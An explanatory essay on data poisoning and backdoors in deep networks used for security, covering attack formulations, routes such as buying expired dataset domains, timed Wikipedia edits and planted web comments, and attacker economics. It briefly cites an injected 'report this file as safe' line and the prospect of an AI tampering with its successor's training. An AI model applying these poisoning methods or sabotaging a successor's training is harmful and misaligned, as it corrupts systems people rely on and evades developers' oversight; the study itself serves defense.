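# Data poisoning as a threat to deep learning in security-sensitive uses

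## What is data poisoning?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine learning model's training data. An attacker adds examples to the data, or alters existing ones, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker does not need to break into the model or even see it, because the developers unknowingly introduce the fault when they train on the poisoned data, even if their code and machines are secure.

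### How a network learns, and why few people read its data

A deep network is a long series of simple calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, of which large networks have billions. Suppose a company wants a network to sort incoming files into safe and harmful. Its engineers gather 100,000 files, each labeled safe or harmful, and start the network with random parameters, so its first outputs are guesses. A formula called the loss measures how far the output for each file is from the label. The training program calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process over the whole collection many times. By the end, the network sorts most files correctly, including files that were not used in training. The engineers supply only files and labels, without any rules for what makes a file harmful, and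 the training program adjusts the parameters to fit misleading examples in the same way as accurate ones.

Builders check few of these examples by hand. Ordinary computer security keeps outsiders away with firewalls and passwords, but *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) points out that the makers of datasets often invite them in, because networks need so much data that their builders automate the collecting or pay others to do it. An outsider can leave corrupted material on the web for a collecting program to pick up, or send it straight to a service that learns from what its users submit, such as a spam filter. According to *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), it is impractical to validate every sample in datasets this large and varied. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy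 of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites an estimate that a language model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. One person would need roughly 60,000 years to read that much text, even without sleeping.

The training pipeline is the series of steps in which people collect, label and filter data, then train or retrain a model on them. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, distinguishes three ways to do the training. A builder can train a network from scratch on collected data. A builder can also download a network that someone else has trained and fine-tune it, which means adjusting it on a smaller set of data. Or the builder can hand the entire job to an outside firm, which may be the attacker.

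### Poisoning as an optimisation inside an optimisation

Write $D$ for the clean examples, $P$ for the poisoned ones, and $L(\theta; S)$ for the loss of a network with parameters $\theta$ on a set of examples $S$. Training on the mixture produces the parameters

$$\theta^*(P) = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta;\, D \cup P).$$

The attacker chooses $P$ from the poisoned sets within reach, which limits both how many examples it holds and how heavily the attacker can alter each one. Call that range of choices $\Delta$, and let $A$ be a score for how well the finished model serves the attacker. The attacker's problem is then

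$$\max_{P \in \Delta} A\big(\theta^*(P)\big).$$

The attacker's search for poisoned examples is the outer problem, and the developers' search for parameters is the inner one. Nobody can score a set of poisoned files just by looking at them, because the score depends on the network that training on them produces. Each guess in the attacker's search therefore requires a training run, and strictly speaking, even changing one byte in one file requires training all over again.

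For some simple models the inner problem has an exact solution, but for deep networks attackers have to approximate one. Goldblum and colleagues describe a method from 2017 that runs a few steps of training and traces their effect backwards to the poisoned example. It used so much memory that its inventors crafted one example at a time, for a network with a single layer. Witches' Brew, a method from 2020, takes a shortcut by shaping the poisoned examples so that the parameter changes they cause in ordinary training point in the same direction as the changes the attacker would make directly. It achieved the first successful targeted attack on networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

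The formula describes the best possible attack, but an attacker can poison data without using the mathematics. Stamping one fixed pattern on a batch of examples and giving them all the same label takes almost no computation, though Cinà and colleagues warn that such crude poison may work less well and be easier to detect.

### What the attacker may want

Different choices of $A$ give different attacks. In untargeted poisoning, also called an availability attack, $A$ is the model's loss on clean files. The attacker wants the company's filter to block invoices and let viruses through more or less at random, until the company switches it off. This is the least stealthy option because, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, the damage appears in the ordinary performance figures. It is also unclear how well it works on deep networks. Cinà and colleagues reviewed attacks that assume the attacker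 can alter a large share of the training set, and they consider it an open question whether anyone could do this in practice.

Targeted poisoning is meant to cause an error on chosen inputs while the rest stays correct. Say the attacker has written one particular virus and wants the filter to pass it. The score now has two parts:

$$A(\theta) = -\big[L(\theta; V) + L(\theta; T)\big],$$

where $V$ is a set of ordinary files with their true labels and $T$ holds the attacker's virus with the label "safe". A high score requires the network to be right about $V$ and wrong about the virus. The attacker then sends the virus as it is, with no further disguise. The drawback is that the attacker must know the file in advance, since poison made for one virus will not usually carry over to the next.

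A backdoor removes that drawback by planting a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, such as an odd string of bytes at the end of a file. In the formula, $T$ becomes a set of harmful files that all carry the string and the label "safe". Once the company has trained on the poison, the attacker can append the string to any virus, including one written a year later. However, the attacker has to alter both the training data and the file at the time of use. Vassilev and colleagues note that no other attack in the literature needs control of both.

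### Who controls the labels

The simplest way to plant that backdoor is to take viruses, append the string, and add them to the training set labeled as safe. This is called label-changing poisoning, and it only works if the attacker can choose the labels or corrupt whoever does. Often the attacker can do neither. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case nearly identical to the file filter, in which anyone may submit files to a shared threat-intelligence service, but antivirus software assigns the labels.

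Attackers can get around this with clean-label poisoning, in which each altered example still has a label that looks correct to a person. For example, an attacker writes and submits harmless programs that contain an unusual string, and the antivirus software correctly labels them safe. The network learns from these accurate labels to associate the string with safe files. The attacker can then append the string to a virus to help it pass as safe.

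An attacker can also use clean-label poison for a targeted attack, through a technique called feature collision. A network turns each input into an internal list of numbers, its features, before classifying it. The attacker adjusts a harmless file until its features nearly match those of the virus. When training teaches the network to classify inputs with similar features as "safe", it classifies the virus as safe too. The method suits fine-tuning, where the part of the network that computes features stays fixed, and is less effective when the attacker does not know that part exactly.

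Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples than attacks that change labels. Researchers have tested targeted clean-label attacks almost entirely on images, where an attacker can change pixels slightly without anyone noticing. Edits to a program are much more constrained because the program must still run afterward.

### What poisoning is not

Several other attacks also get a virus past the filter. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish the attacks by what the attacker controls.

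| Attack | What the attacker changes | In the file filter |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Examples used in training | Submits files on which the company later trains |
| Evasion | An input, while the model is in use | Pads a virus with harmless code until an honestly trained filter passes it |
| Weight tampering (model poisoning) | The parameters themselves | Swaps the filter's parameter file for a doctored copy |
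| Hidden instructions (indirect prompt injection) | Text that a language model reads while in use | Writes "report this file as safe" inside a file that a language model will assess |

Data poisoning changes a model's parameters, so the fault persists in every copy of the model and every product built on it until someone retrains or repairs the model. Evasion and hidden instructions leave the parameters unchanged, so the model is as sound after the attack as it was before.

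Data poisoning is not always clearly separate from other attacks. In federated learning, many devices train on their own data and send only parameter changes to a central server, so a hostile participant can corrupt either the data or the changes. A web page with hidden instructions attacks a model that reads it during use, and it may also become poison if a developer collects it for training. A backdoor looks like evasion when it is used, because the attacker alters an input, but the odd string would have no effect on a filter that had not been poisoned.

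### How to tell whether an attack worked

Three numbers describe most experiments. The poisoning rate is the share of poisoned examples in the training set, so 500 poisoned files among 100,000 give a rate of 0.5%. Accuracy on clean data is the share of ordinary test files that the trained model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. If the attacker appends the trigger to 200 viruses and the filter lets 190 through, the attack success rate is 95%.

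None of these numbers means much alone. An attack success rate needs a baseline, because a filter that already misses 30% of viruses gives the attacker a 30% success rate without any poisoning. Poisoning rates need to be converted into the work they require of the attacker. Cinà and colleagues class anything up to 10% of the training set as a small amount, but for the file filter, 10% would mean getting 10,000 files past its owners.

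The most important combination for security is high accuracy on clean data with a high attack success rate, which an ordinary accuracy test cannot detect. The company tests its filter on files like those its customers send. None of them ends in the odd string, so the test never sets off the planted behaviour. Attackers choose triggers that are rare in normal use for this reason, since a common one would set off the backdoor by accident and reveal it. Zhao and colleagues describe how large networks can memorise poisoned samples without performing noticeably worse on benign ones. A bigger test set of the same kind does not help. It can even mislead the engineers if they set aside part of the poisoned collection for testing, because any poisoned files in it carry the attacker's labels and the test counts the backdoored filter as correct when it agrees with them.

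Every poisoning result depends on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In a white-box experiment, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the design of the network. In a black-box experiment, the attacker knows little or nothing about it. In most black-box poisoning, the attacker gathers similar data, trains a substitute model, crafts the poison against that model and hopes it also works on the real one. White-box results help identify the worst case, but they are weak evidence of what an outsider could do to a real company.

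### From worms to deep networks

Data poisoning predates the current generation of networks. The first attacks date from 2006, when researchers misled a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and an attack on a spam filter followed in 2008. These attacks relied on tricks specific to each application. In 2012 researchers first formulated poisoning as the two-level problem above, for support vector machines, a simpler kind of classifier. According to Cinà and colleagues, targeted poisoning and backdoors both appeared in 2017. That year, in *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues poisoned image classifiers by adding a small patch to some training pictures and changing their labels, and Chen and colleagues planted backdoors in face recognition with triggers such as sunglasses.

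### When a deployment is security-sensitive

A deployment is security-sensitive when the model's decision protects something that an adversary wants to reach, steal or damage. This depends on how the model is used, so a face recognition model is security-sensitive when it controls entry to a laboratory but not when it sorts holiday photographs, where a stranger gains nothing from its mistakes. High stakes alone are not enough. A flood forecast matters a great deal, but few people stand to gain from making it wrong.

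Exposure is the degree to which a deployment combines a decision worth corrupting with training data that an attacker can reach. The file filter is highly exposed because virus writers profit from its mistakes and also write every harmful file in its training set.

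## Why would an attacker poison the training data of a security system?

In December 2017 Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, argued that the spread of deep learning into protective work gives attackers a reason to corrupt it. Their argument runs like this:

1. Organisations now rely on deep networks for face recognition, fingerprint identification, spam filtering, malware detection and driving.
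2. Anyone who defeats such a network gains something of value, such as entry to a building or device that should be closed to them.
3. Deep networks need large training sets, and that need gives attackers a way in.
4. A few added examples are enough, even for an attacker who knows nothing about the model, so the threat is real.

The claim about the use of deep learning in security has held up. Chen and colleagues supported it with press reports and company web pages, including two headlines about what face recognition would replace at airports. The evidence of adoption is stronger now. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI systems, cites a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI at least several times a week, and reports that the Defense Department went from 254 AI contracts to 657 in the year to August 2023. But these figures cover AI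 of every kind, so they don't show how many doors or accounts are protected by neural networks.

The value of a backdoor depends on what the attacker can do with the access it gives. One of Chen and colleagues' examples is a banking app that customers unlock with their face. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, an economic analysis of online crime, explains why getting into an account is easier than getting money out of it. Banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them, so thieves need "money mules", people who accept a reversible transfer and send the money on by an irreversible route. Each mule lasts for one or two transfers, so the supply of mules limits the business, and stolen bank passwords sell for a tiny fraction of what the accounts hold. A thief with a backdoor in the face check would have the same trouble getting the money out as a thief with a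 password. A spy whose goal is to get inside a laboratory doesn't have this problem.

An attacker who defeats the neural network may still not get past the security system. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detection as layers that combine machine learning with other techniques. The system uses deep learning mainly in the bottom layer, which few events reach, and a spammer has to get past every layer.

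An attacker can easily get poisoned data into a training set that a company collects from the web or from its users. But Chen and colleagues say that companies typically have an in-house team label their data, and for an office badge system they imagine an insider on that team. They call insiders the main security threat at the time but cite only two web articles, from 2015 and 2017, which is weak evidence for an assumption their badge example depends on.

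Their experiments do support the claim that a few examples are enough. About 50 poisoned images in a training set of around 600,000 gave an attack success rate above 90%. This makes poisoning feasible, but an attacker who wants to defeat a network will also consider other methods, and the 2017 argument only partly explains why they would choose poisoning.

### Poisoning compared with the alternatives

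Evasion, the closest alternative to poisoning, needs no access to training data, but it fails when the attacker cannot alter the input. Researchers at the University of Maryland, who developed a clean-label attack, give the example of a security gate where staff make people take off hats and sunglasses, so an intruder cannot change her appearance. They also imagine an attacker who wants airport security to flag an innocent traveler but cannot disguise that traveler without the traveler noticing. Poisoning the training data could work in both cases because it does not require changing the face at the gate. *The Hammer and the Nut* (2021), a paper on poisoning simpler classifiers, makes the same point about staffed security.

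The example of the guard supports targeted poisoning better than it supports backdoors. If a backdoor's trigger is a pair of sunglasses, the guard removes the trigger along with the disguise. The example works for an attacker who has poisoned the model to misread one person's bare face, but that attacker has to prepare new poison for the next person. The Maryland researchers illustrate their attack with a classifier that confuses fish and dogs, which is a very different setting from a guarded gate.

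Where nobody inspects the person, a backdoor has an advantage over an evasion attack because more than one person can use it. An earlier evasion attack on face recognition required glasses made specially for each attacker's face. Chen and colleagues used ordinary glasses as the trigger, so anyone who knew which pair to wear could use the backdoor. They also wanted a different pair to have no effect, which would keep rival criminals from using the backdoor.

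A backdoor also stays inactive until someone uses it, and it spares the attacker from searching for an evasion by trial and error. That search requires sending attempts to the live system, where the owners may notice them, and Facebook's outer layers are there partly to block such probing.

The largest potential advantage of poisoning is the number of victims it can reach. Herley calls an attack scalable when doubling the number of victims adds very little to the cost. Most attacks are not scalable, but poisoning a model that thousands of companies use would be. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical case set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence, after spending billions on breaking into systems one at a time, poisons a coding assistant that then writes vulnerable software for banks, defense contractors and government agencies. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) considers a simpler way to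 reach many victims, in which the attacker releases a model that already contains the backdoor and other developers build on it. However, Herley observes that attacks on millions of people are hard to hide and that they alert defenders. If one use of a shared backdoor were exposed, the vendor could repair it for every customer.

It is harder to see why an attacker would choose poisoning over ordinary intrusion or bribery. An attacker who can bribe someone on the data team can probably bribe someone to open the door, which gives access the same day. Poisoning makes sense if the only available accomplice can neither open doors nor change the model directly. Chen and colleagues note that poisoning needs only one member of the data team, whereas changing the model directly requires access to it. Poisoning may also leave less evidence. Banerjee and Aarne explain that engineers can spot crude changes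 to a model's parameters by comparing it with saved copies, while poisoned examples leave no obvious traces in the finished model.

### Delay, failure and retraining

Poisoning is slow because the attacker has to wait for the developers to collect the data, train the model and release it. An outside attacker does not know when any of this will happen.

The developers may also never train on the poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne describe attacks on the web text behind large language models as "spray and pray", because the attacker cannot control what survives filtering. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate that a comment planted on a random web page has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training set. An attacker can compensate by planting more. If each attempt has a chance $q$ of getting through and the attack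 needs $n$ examples, the attacker must expect to make $n/q$ attempts. A low $q$ means more attempts, but the attack remains possible for anyone who can automate them.

Later training can weaken what the network has learned. Graf and colleagues trained language models on text that favored one company over a rival, then trained them further on clean conversations, as developers normally do. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. All the models were far smaller than commercial ones, so the trend may not continue at larger sizes.

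Security models face the same problem each time their owners update them. In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) planted backdoors in image classifiers by poisoning 10% of the training data once, then fine-tuned the models 15 times on clean images that gradually changed, to imitate real-world data drift. The backdoors had attack success rates of at least 99% in the initial models and faded over successive updates. When Li and colleagues made the parameter changes much larger at one point in each update and then shrank them again, most backdoors fell below 50% success after a single update, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed high.

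An attacker can respond by poisoning every update, which makes the backdoor last longer but requires repeated access. More conspicuous triggers also last longer but are easier to spot. These experiments used two collections of small, simple images, and earlier studies found that fine-tuning does not reliably remove backdoors from models whose data do not drift. *Malice in Agentland* lists a backdoor that survives clean fine-tuning as one of the main risks in the supply of AI models. Neither an attacker nor a defender can therefore be sure whether a backdoor will survive an update.

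Alternatives to poisoning also often take fewer resources. Apruzzese and colleagues expect a real attacker to choose the strategy that achieves the objective with the fewest resources. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, by Allodi, Massacci and Williams, reaches a similar conclusion about conventional hacking. In the model, criminals put off developing a new attack because it takes a large initial investment, and they keep using what they have. The model predicts that mass attackers will exploit only one vulnerability per version of a program and prefer the simple ones, and data on two million attack signatures support this. Poisoning also takes a large initial investment, so by the same reasoning attackers would put it off for as long as old methods keep working, although Allodi and colleagues did not study poisoning.

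### When poisoning pays

All of these considerations fit into one condition. Poisoning pays when

$$p_{\text{used}} \times p_{\text{learned}} \times p_{\text{exploited}} \times G \;>\; C_{\text{access}} + C_{\text{preparation}} + C_{\text{punishment}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{used}}$ is the chance that the developers train on enough of the poison, $p_{\text{learned}}$ is the chance that the model picks up the behaviour if they do, and $p_{\text{exploited}}$ is the chance that the attacker can then take advantage of the behaviour before someone removes it. $G$ is the gain if everything works. The costs are those of reaching the data, making the poison, and the expected punishment, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

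The condition is a version of Herley's rule that a criminal's average gain must exceed the cost. In his rule, the average includes failed attacks and the cost includes finding victims and turning access into money, so an attack that works in a demonstration can still lose money as a business. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing passwords from the names of people's dogs. This may open an occasional bank account, but learning the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the names are worth.

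Researchers have measured little of what an attacker must spend or risk. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on machine learning attacks and defenses, published at leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports about 76 hours on a graphics processor to choose the most effective poison for one small benchmark, or roughly $230 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. If this is typical, computing matters little to an attacker compared with labor, access and the risk of prison.

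The following example, with invented numbers, shows how the condition works for a gang that wants to get viruses past the file filter described earlier.

| Quantity | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Chance that the company trains on enough of the gang's files | 50% |
| Chance that the filter learns the backdoor | 80% |
| Chance that the gang can use it before the company removes it | 50% |
| Gain from 40 viruses at $5,000 each | $200,000 |
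| Cost of access | $10,000 |
| Cost of preparation | $15,000 |
| Likely punishment (1% chance of losing $500,000) | $5,000 |

The three chances multiply to 20%, so the gang can expect to gain $40,000 for a cost of $30,000, a profit of only $10,000. If the chance that the company uses the files drops from 50% to 30%, the expected gain falls to $24,000, which is less than the cost.

A profit of $10,000 makes poisoning better than doing nothing, but the gang could instead disguise each virus by hand. Suppose that this costs $1,000 per virus and always works, and that adding the trigger to a virus costs nothing. If the backdoor were also certain to work, paying the one-off $30,000 for poisoning would be cheaper than disguising more than 30 viruses.

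The backdoor works only one time in five, though, and when it fails the gang has to disguise the viruses anyway. For $N$ viruses, the attempt saves $1,000 \times N$ dollars with a chance of 20%, so it is worth making only if

$$0.2 \times 1{,}000 \times N > 30{,}000, \quad\text{or}\quad N > 150.$$

With 40 viruses, the gang should forget about poisoning. Disguising them all costs $40,000 and leaves a profit of $160,000.

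The answer depends on the gang's circumstances. If the gang has no way to disguise its viruses, only the first calculation applies, and 40 viruses are enough. If hundreds of companies use the same filter, the gang may reach 150 uses in a week. But if it sends ten viruses a month to one company, the backdoor has to survive every update for more than 15 months.

### Who has a motive

The condition describes criminals best, and their motive depends heavily on the target. For the most advanced general-purpose models, Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated groups off their list of main threats, because ransomware and data theft pay better for less technical effort. They consider a scheme in which someone poisons a model used by hedge funds so that it favors certain shares, and buys those shares first. They think this is too unreliable, since nobody can predict how much the model will influence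 actual trades, and regulators watch for unusual trades. A spam or virus filter is a more natural target because criminals profit directly from its mistakes, but those profits are limited too. Herley cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers responsible for a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners $2.7 million.

Insiders have the easiest access. Banerjee and Aarne rate them as moderately likely attackers and suggest they could be motivated by recruitment by a foreign intelligence service, ideology, or a personal grievance. They are particularly worried about senior executives, who can often override security controls. Insiders face considerable legal risk, but its extent is partly unclear. US espionage law covers employees who act for a foreign government, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that tests whether computer-crime law covers an employee who corrupts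 a model through access the employer granted. Insiders can also include people who are not employees. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) points out that developers of language models often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate.

Competitors mostly want to influence what a model recommends. A seller can create fake users whose ratings push a product up the list. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes such attackers as weighing the cost of each fake entry against its return and trying to stay hidden so that the benefit lasts. Graf and colleagues poisoned language models so that they favored one of two rivals, such as Boeing and Airbus, which could serve marketing as well as propaganda. Companies may also poison data in self-defense. Goldblum and colleagues describe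 how a social media company could alter the pictures it publishes so that rivals who train on them get a useless model. These motives are credible, but few of them involve security systems.

States can mostly ignore financial costs and returns. They can wait years, pay for access that no gang could afford, and count a military advantage as the gain. The main restraint on them is the risk that the victim identifies them and retaliates. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers and give the example of a drone that works normally until it sees a certain marking and then refuses to attack. This ranking is an expert judgment, and the precedents behind it, such as the Triton malware aimed at industrial control systems, are conventional cyberattacks. Banerjee and Aarne also think states are unlikely, for now, to poison models simply to make them worse. They rate terrorist groups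 as moderately likely to try something crude, such as poisoning a public dataset. Finally, they expect that an AI system with goals of its own could, in the near future, tamper with the training of its successor.

The attack is easiest for protesters, because they only need to alter their own data. Goldblum and colleagues describe several tools for people who object to companies and governments collecting their photographs for face recognition. Fawkes changes a photograph slightly before its owner posts it, so that a system trained on it will fail to recognise the person later, but other researchers found that it did not work against real systems. LowKey, which is available as a web tool, did evade commercial ones. With FoggySight, users upload decoy photographs to protect other people. Someone who uses these tools runs little risk of punishment and does not need to profit from the attack,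 so even a small chance of success may be worth the effort.

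## How does poison get into the training data, and how much is needed?

An attacker can get poison into the training data by different routes, which vary in how much of each example the attacker controls and how likely the developers are to train on it.

### Routes into the pipeline

A member of the data team has the surest route, because they can add complete examples with any label. A hired labeler has less control, because the company normally chooses which files they see. The labeler can mark a virus as safe but cannot attach a trigger to it, so planting a backdoor this way would also require an accomplice who submits files. It is unclear how easily an attacker could get such a job. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues) notes that researchers have studied the infiltration of contractors less than the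 poisoning of the web.

An attacker can add poisoned data without working for the company if the company retrains its model on what users send. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) say in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that many developers do this. The attacker then controls the input completely but often has to guess how the company will label it.

An attacker who publishes a trained model controls all of its training, and the victim never handles the poisoned data. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) describes public repositories where anyone can upload a fine-tuned model and where such models get thousands of downloads with little scrutiny beyond their benchmark scores. Unlike any other outsider, this attacker can test the backdoor before release, but it is hard to get the right victim to choose this model over thousands of others.

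In federated learning, poisoned data can enter through any participant, because the central server never sees the data. Defenses that look for participants whose contributions seem malicious can miss it. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes an experiment in which another team poisoned less than 10% of the training data and spread it across honest participants. The backdoor worked more than 85% of the time, and the defenses missed it because they were built to find dishonest participants.

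Anyone can publish on the web, and an attacker who does so has unusual control over language models. These models learn by predicting the next token of a text, so whoever writes a page supplies both the inputs and their labels. But the writer normally cannot control whether a developer will collect the page. Most research on poisoning skipped this problem and assumed that the attacker could change the training set.

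### Buying expired domains

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, were the first to show how an outsider could guarantee that poison ends up in a large dataset. Their main attack exploits how people share image datasets. Maintainers publish a list of web addresses, each with a caption or label, because hundreds of millions of pictures take up too much storage to pass around and many raise copyright or privacy problems. Everyone who wants the dataset then downloads the pictures from the original websites.

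The dataset's list of image addresses stays fixed after publication, but the content at those addresses can change. Owners sometimes let their domain names expire, and anyone can then buy them. The new owner can put any picture at the old address, and everyone who downloads the dataset after that will get it. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the downloader see different content at the same address.

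To find out how much of ten datasets an attacker could control by buying expired domains, researchers looked up every domain in them from two locations in both May and August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either of two collections of captioned images, LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets, although a table in the revised paper gives slightly lower figures, from at least 0.01% to at least 0.61%. The three oldest datasets, PubFig, FaceScrub and VGG Face, are collections of celebrity faces, and older datasets contain more dead web addresses. But even COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released, because collecting it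 had taken nearly a year and some of the domains collected first had already expired.

The attack only affects people who download a dataset after the attacker buys the domains, so Carlini and colleagues checked whether people still downloaded these datasets. They bought six domains from each dataset and received about 15 million requests a month. About 77% of the traffic carried the signature of img2dataset, the most popular tool for downloading such datasets, so most requests very likely came from people collecting the pictures. To exclude web crawlers and other visitors, the team counted an internet address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the pictures the team controlled in that dataset, and if these made up at least half of its requests to the team's domains. By this strict test, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. They served no images, so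 nobody's data changed.

The main limit on the attack is that an attacker who buys a domain controls its pictures but not their captions, which remain in the published list. The attacker therefore has to find domains whose captions already suit the plan. To teach a model that a certain photograph shows a dog, for example, the attacker needs addresses whose captions mention dogs.

Carlini and colleagues tested a poisoning attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They picked captions on domains that cost no more than $1,000 in total, replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on the result. In 60% of cases, the model gave the chosen photograph the label they wanted. In a second test, they made a filter for sexual images flag a harmless picture more than 90% of the time. However, they chose their ten target labels from those that appeared in several captions on domains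 within the budget. An attacker who needs a rare label, such as the name of one company's security guard, may find no suitable caption at any price.

### Timing an edit to Wikipedia

The second attack needs no money. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and other editors undo most vandalism within minutes, but developers train on complete copies of the site that Wikipedia releases on a regular schedule. If a false sentence is on a page when the copying program reaches it, it stays in that copy for good, even if an editor deletes it from the site a minute later. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning.

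The attacker has to know when the program will reach a particular article. Copying the English Wikipedia starts on the 1st and 20th of each month and takes nearly a day. Several programs divide the articles between them, and each works through its share in order of article number at a steady speed. Wikipedia publishes the starting time. If the previous copying run began at $t_{0,\text{prev}}$ and reached article $i$ at $t_{i,\text{prev}}$, then a run that begins at $t_0$ should reach it at about

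$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}}).$$

An attacker can work out when Wikipedia copied each article, which Wikipedia does not publish, by checking which edits made it into the copy. After allowing for errors, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could place an edit within an hour of when an article is copied. About 32% of the reversed edits in their data stayed up for more than an hour.

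A malicious edit to Wikipedia can fail because it comes too late for the copy used in training, or so early that someone removes it first. Researchers estimated that, with the best timing, 6.5% of malicious edits would survive in the English copy. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison, and the rate in the most vulnerable was 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so their timing is easier to predict. The researchers calculated these rates from past records and made no edits themselves. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals, so nobody could poison 6.5% of the encyclopedia in practice. But an attacker may need only a few articles, and can try again on the same article if an editor undoes the first attempt.

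### What has changed since 2023

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets and suggested publishing a cryptographic hash with each address. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it no longer matches if someone swaps the image. According to their revised paper, six datasets added image hashes: CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The team also added an option to img2dataset for checking hashes. FaceScrub and PubFig already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. Three large datasets released after the warning, MMC4, RefinedWeb and OBELISC, had no hashes when the paper was revised.

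Wikipedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness in their copying process. Fixing it would protect only a tiny part of the text now used to train language models. Wikipedia accounts for 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open collection of training text, and most of the rest comes from general crawls of the web. To poison that larger part, an attacker needs a way to write on other people's websites.

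Graf and colleagues found one in public comment sections. Their estimate that a random page has a 0.13% chance of carrying a planted comment into the training set is the product of three measurements:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013.$$

Researchers found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 crawled pages. They then replaced existing comments with their own in stored copies of the pages, and 71.9% of these survived when a program extracted the plain text. Of the extracted pages, 5.5% passed the filters for length, language and quality that the makers of Dolma 3 use. Advertisements, the other route they examined, failed completely because websites load them separately, so their text is missing from the page that the crawler saves.

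At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the training set. Only about 6,500 of those pages would have a comment section where the attacker could post. However, Graf and colleagues did not post on real websites, and some sites may have protections against automated comments that their method could not detect. They also used a single set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

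The figure of 250 comes from the experiment by Souly and colleagues described below, and the two results are hard to combine. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, while the poisoned documents in that experiment averaged 1,680 tokens and consisted largely of gibberish. Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removes this kind of gibberish, but about two-thirds of planted claims written in normal prose kept their meaning after rewriting.

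### Percentages and numbers

Until recently, researchers usually stated the amount of poison as a percentage of the training set, which can be misleading. In Carlini and colleagues' table, $1,000 bought at least 0.61% of FaceScrub but only 0.01% of LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. That is about 600 images from FaceScrub and more than 230,000 from LAION-2B-en. Which purchase is better for an attacker depends on whether the percentage or the number of poisoned examples determines an attack's success.

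Schwarzschild and colleagues were among the first to question whether the percentage of poisoned data is a useful measure. They took image datasets of different sizes and poisoned 1% of each. As the datasets grew, some attacks became more effective and others less effective, so an attack's success at 1% of one dataset did not predict its success at 1% of another.

They also found that an attack's success depended heavily on the details of the experiment. They re-created four well-known attacks as closely as they could in the original settings, then ran all four in the same standard tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. In these tests, the attacker could make only slight changes to each picture.

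| Attack | Original setting | Fine-tuning, known network | Fine-tuning, unknown network | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

Developers commonly flip and crop training pictures at random to get more out of them, and this alone cut the success rate of feature collision to 51% and of convex polytope to 19%. Flipping the target picture from left to right left feature collision working only 7% of the time. This matters for attacks on cameras, which never capture exactly the same picture twice.

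Two newer attacks did better in some of these tests. Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time in fine-tuning when the attacker knew the network. Witches' Brew, the method described earlier that imitates the attacker's preferred parameter changes, succeeded 26% of the time in training from scratch. No attack was best in every setting. All the attacks in these tests use pictures with plausible labels, so the results are weak evidence about cruder poison with false labels, which networks learn more easily.

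### How a network learns a rare pattern

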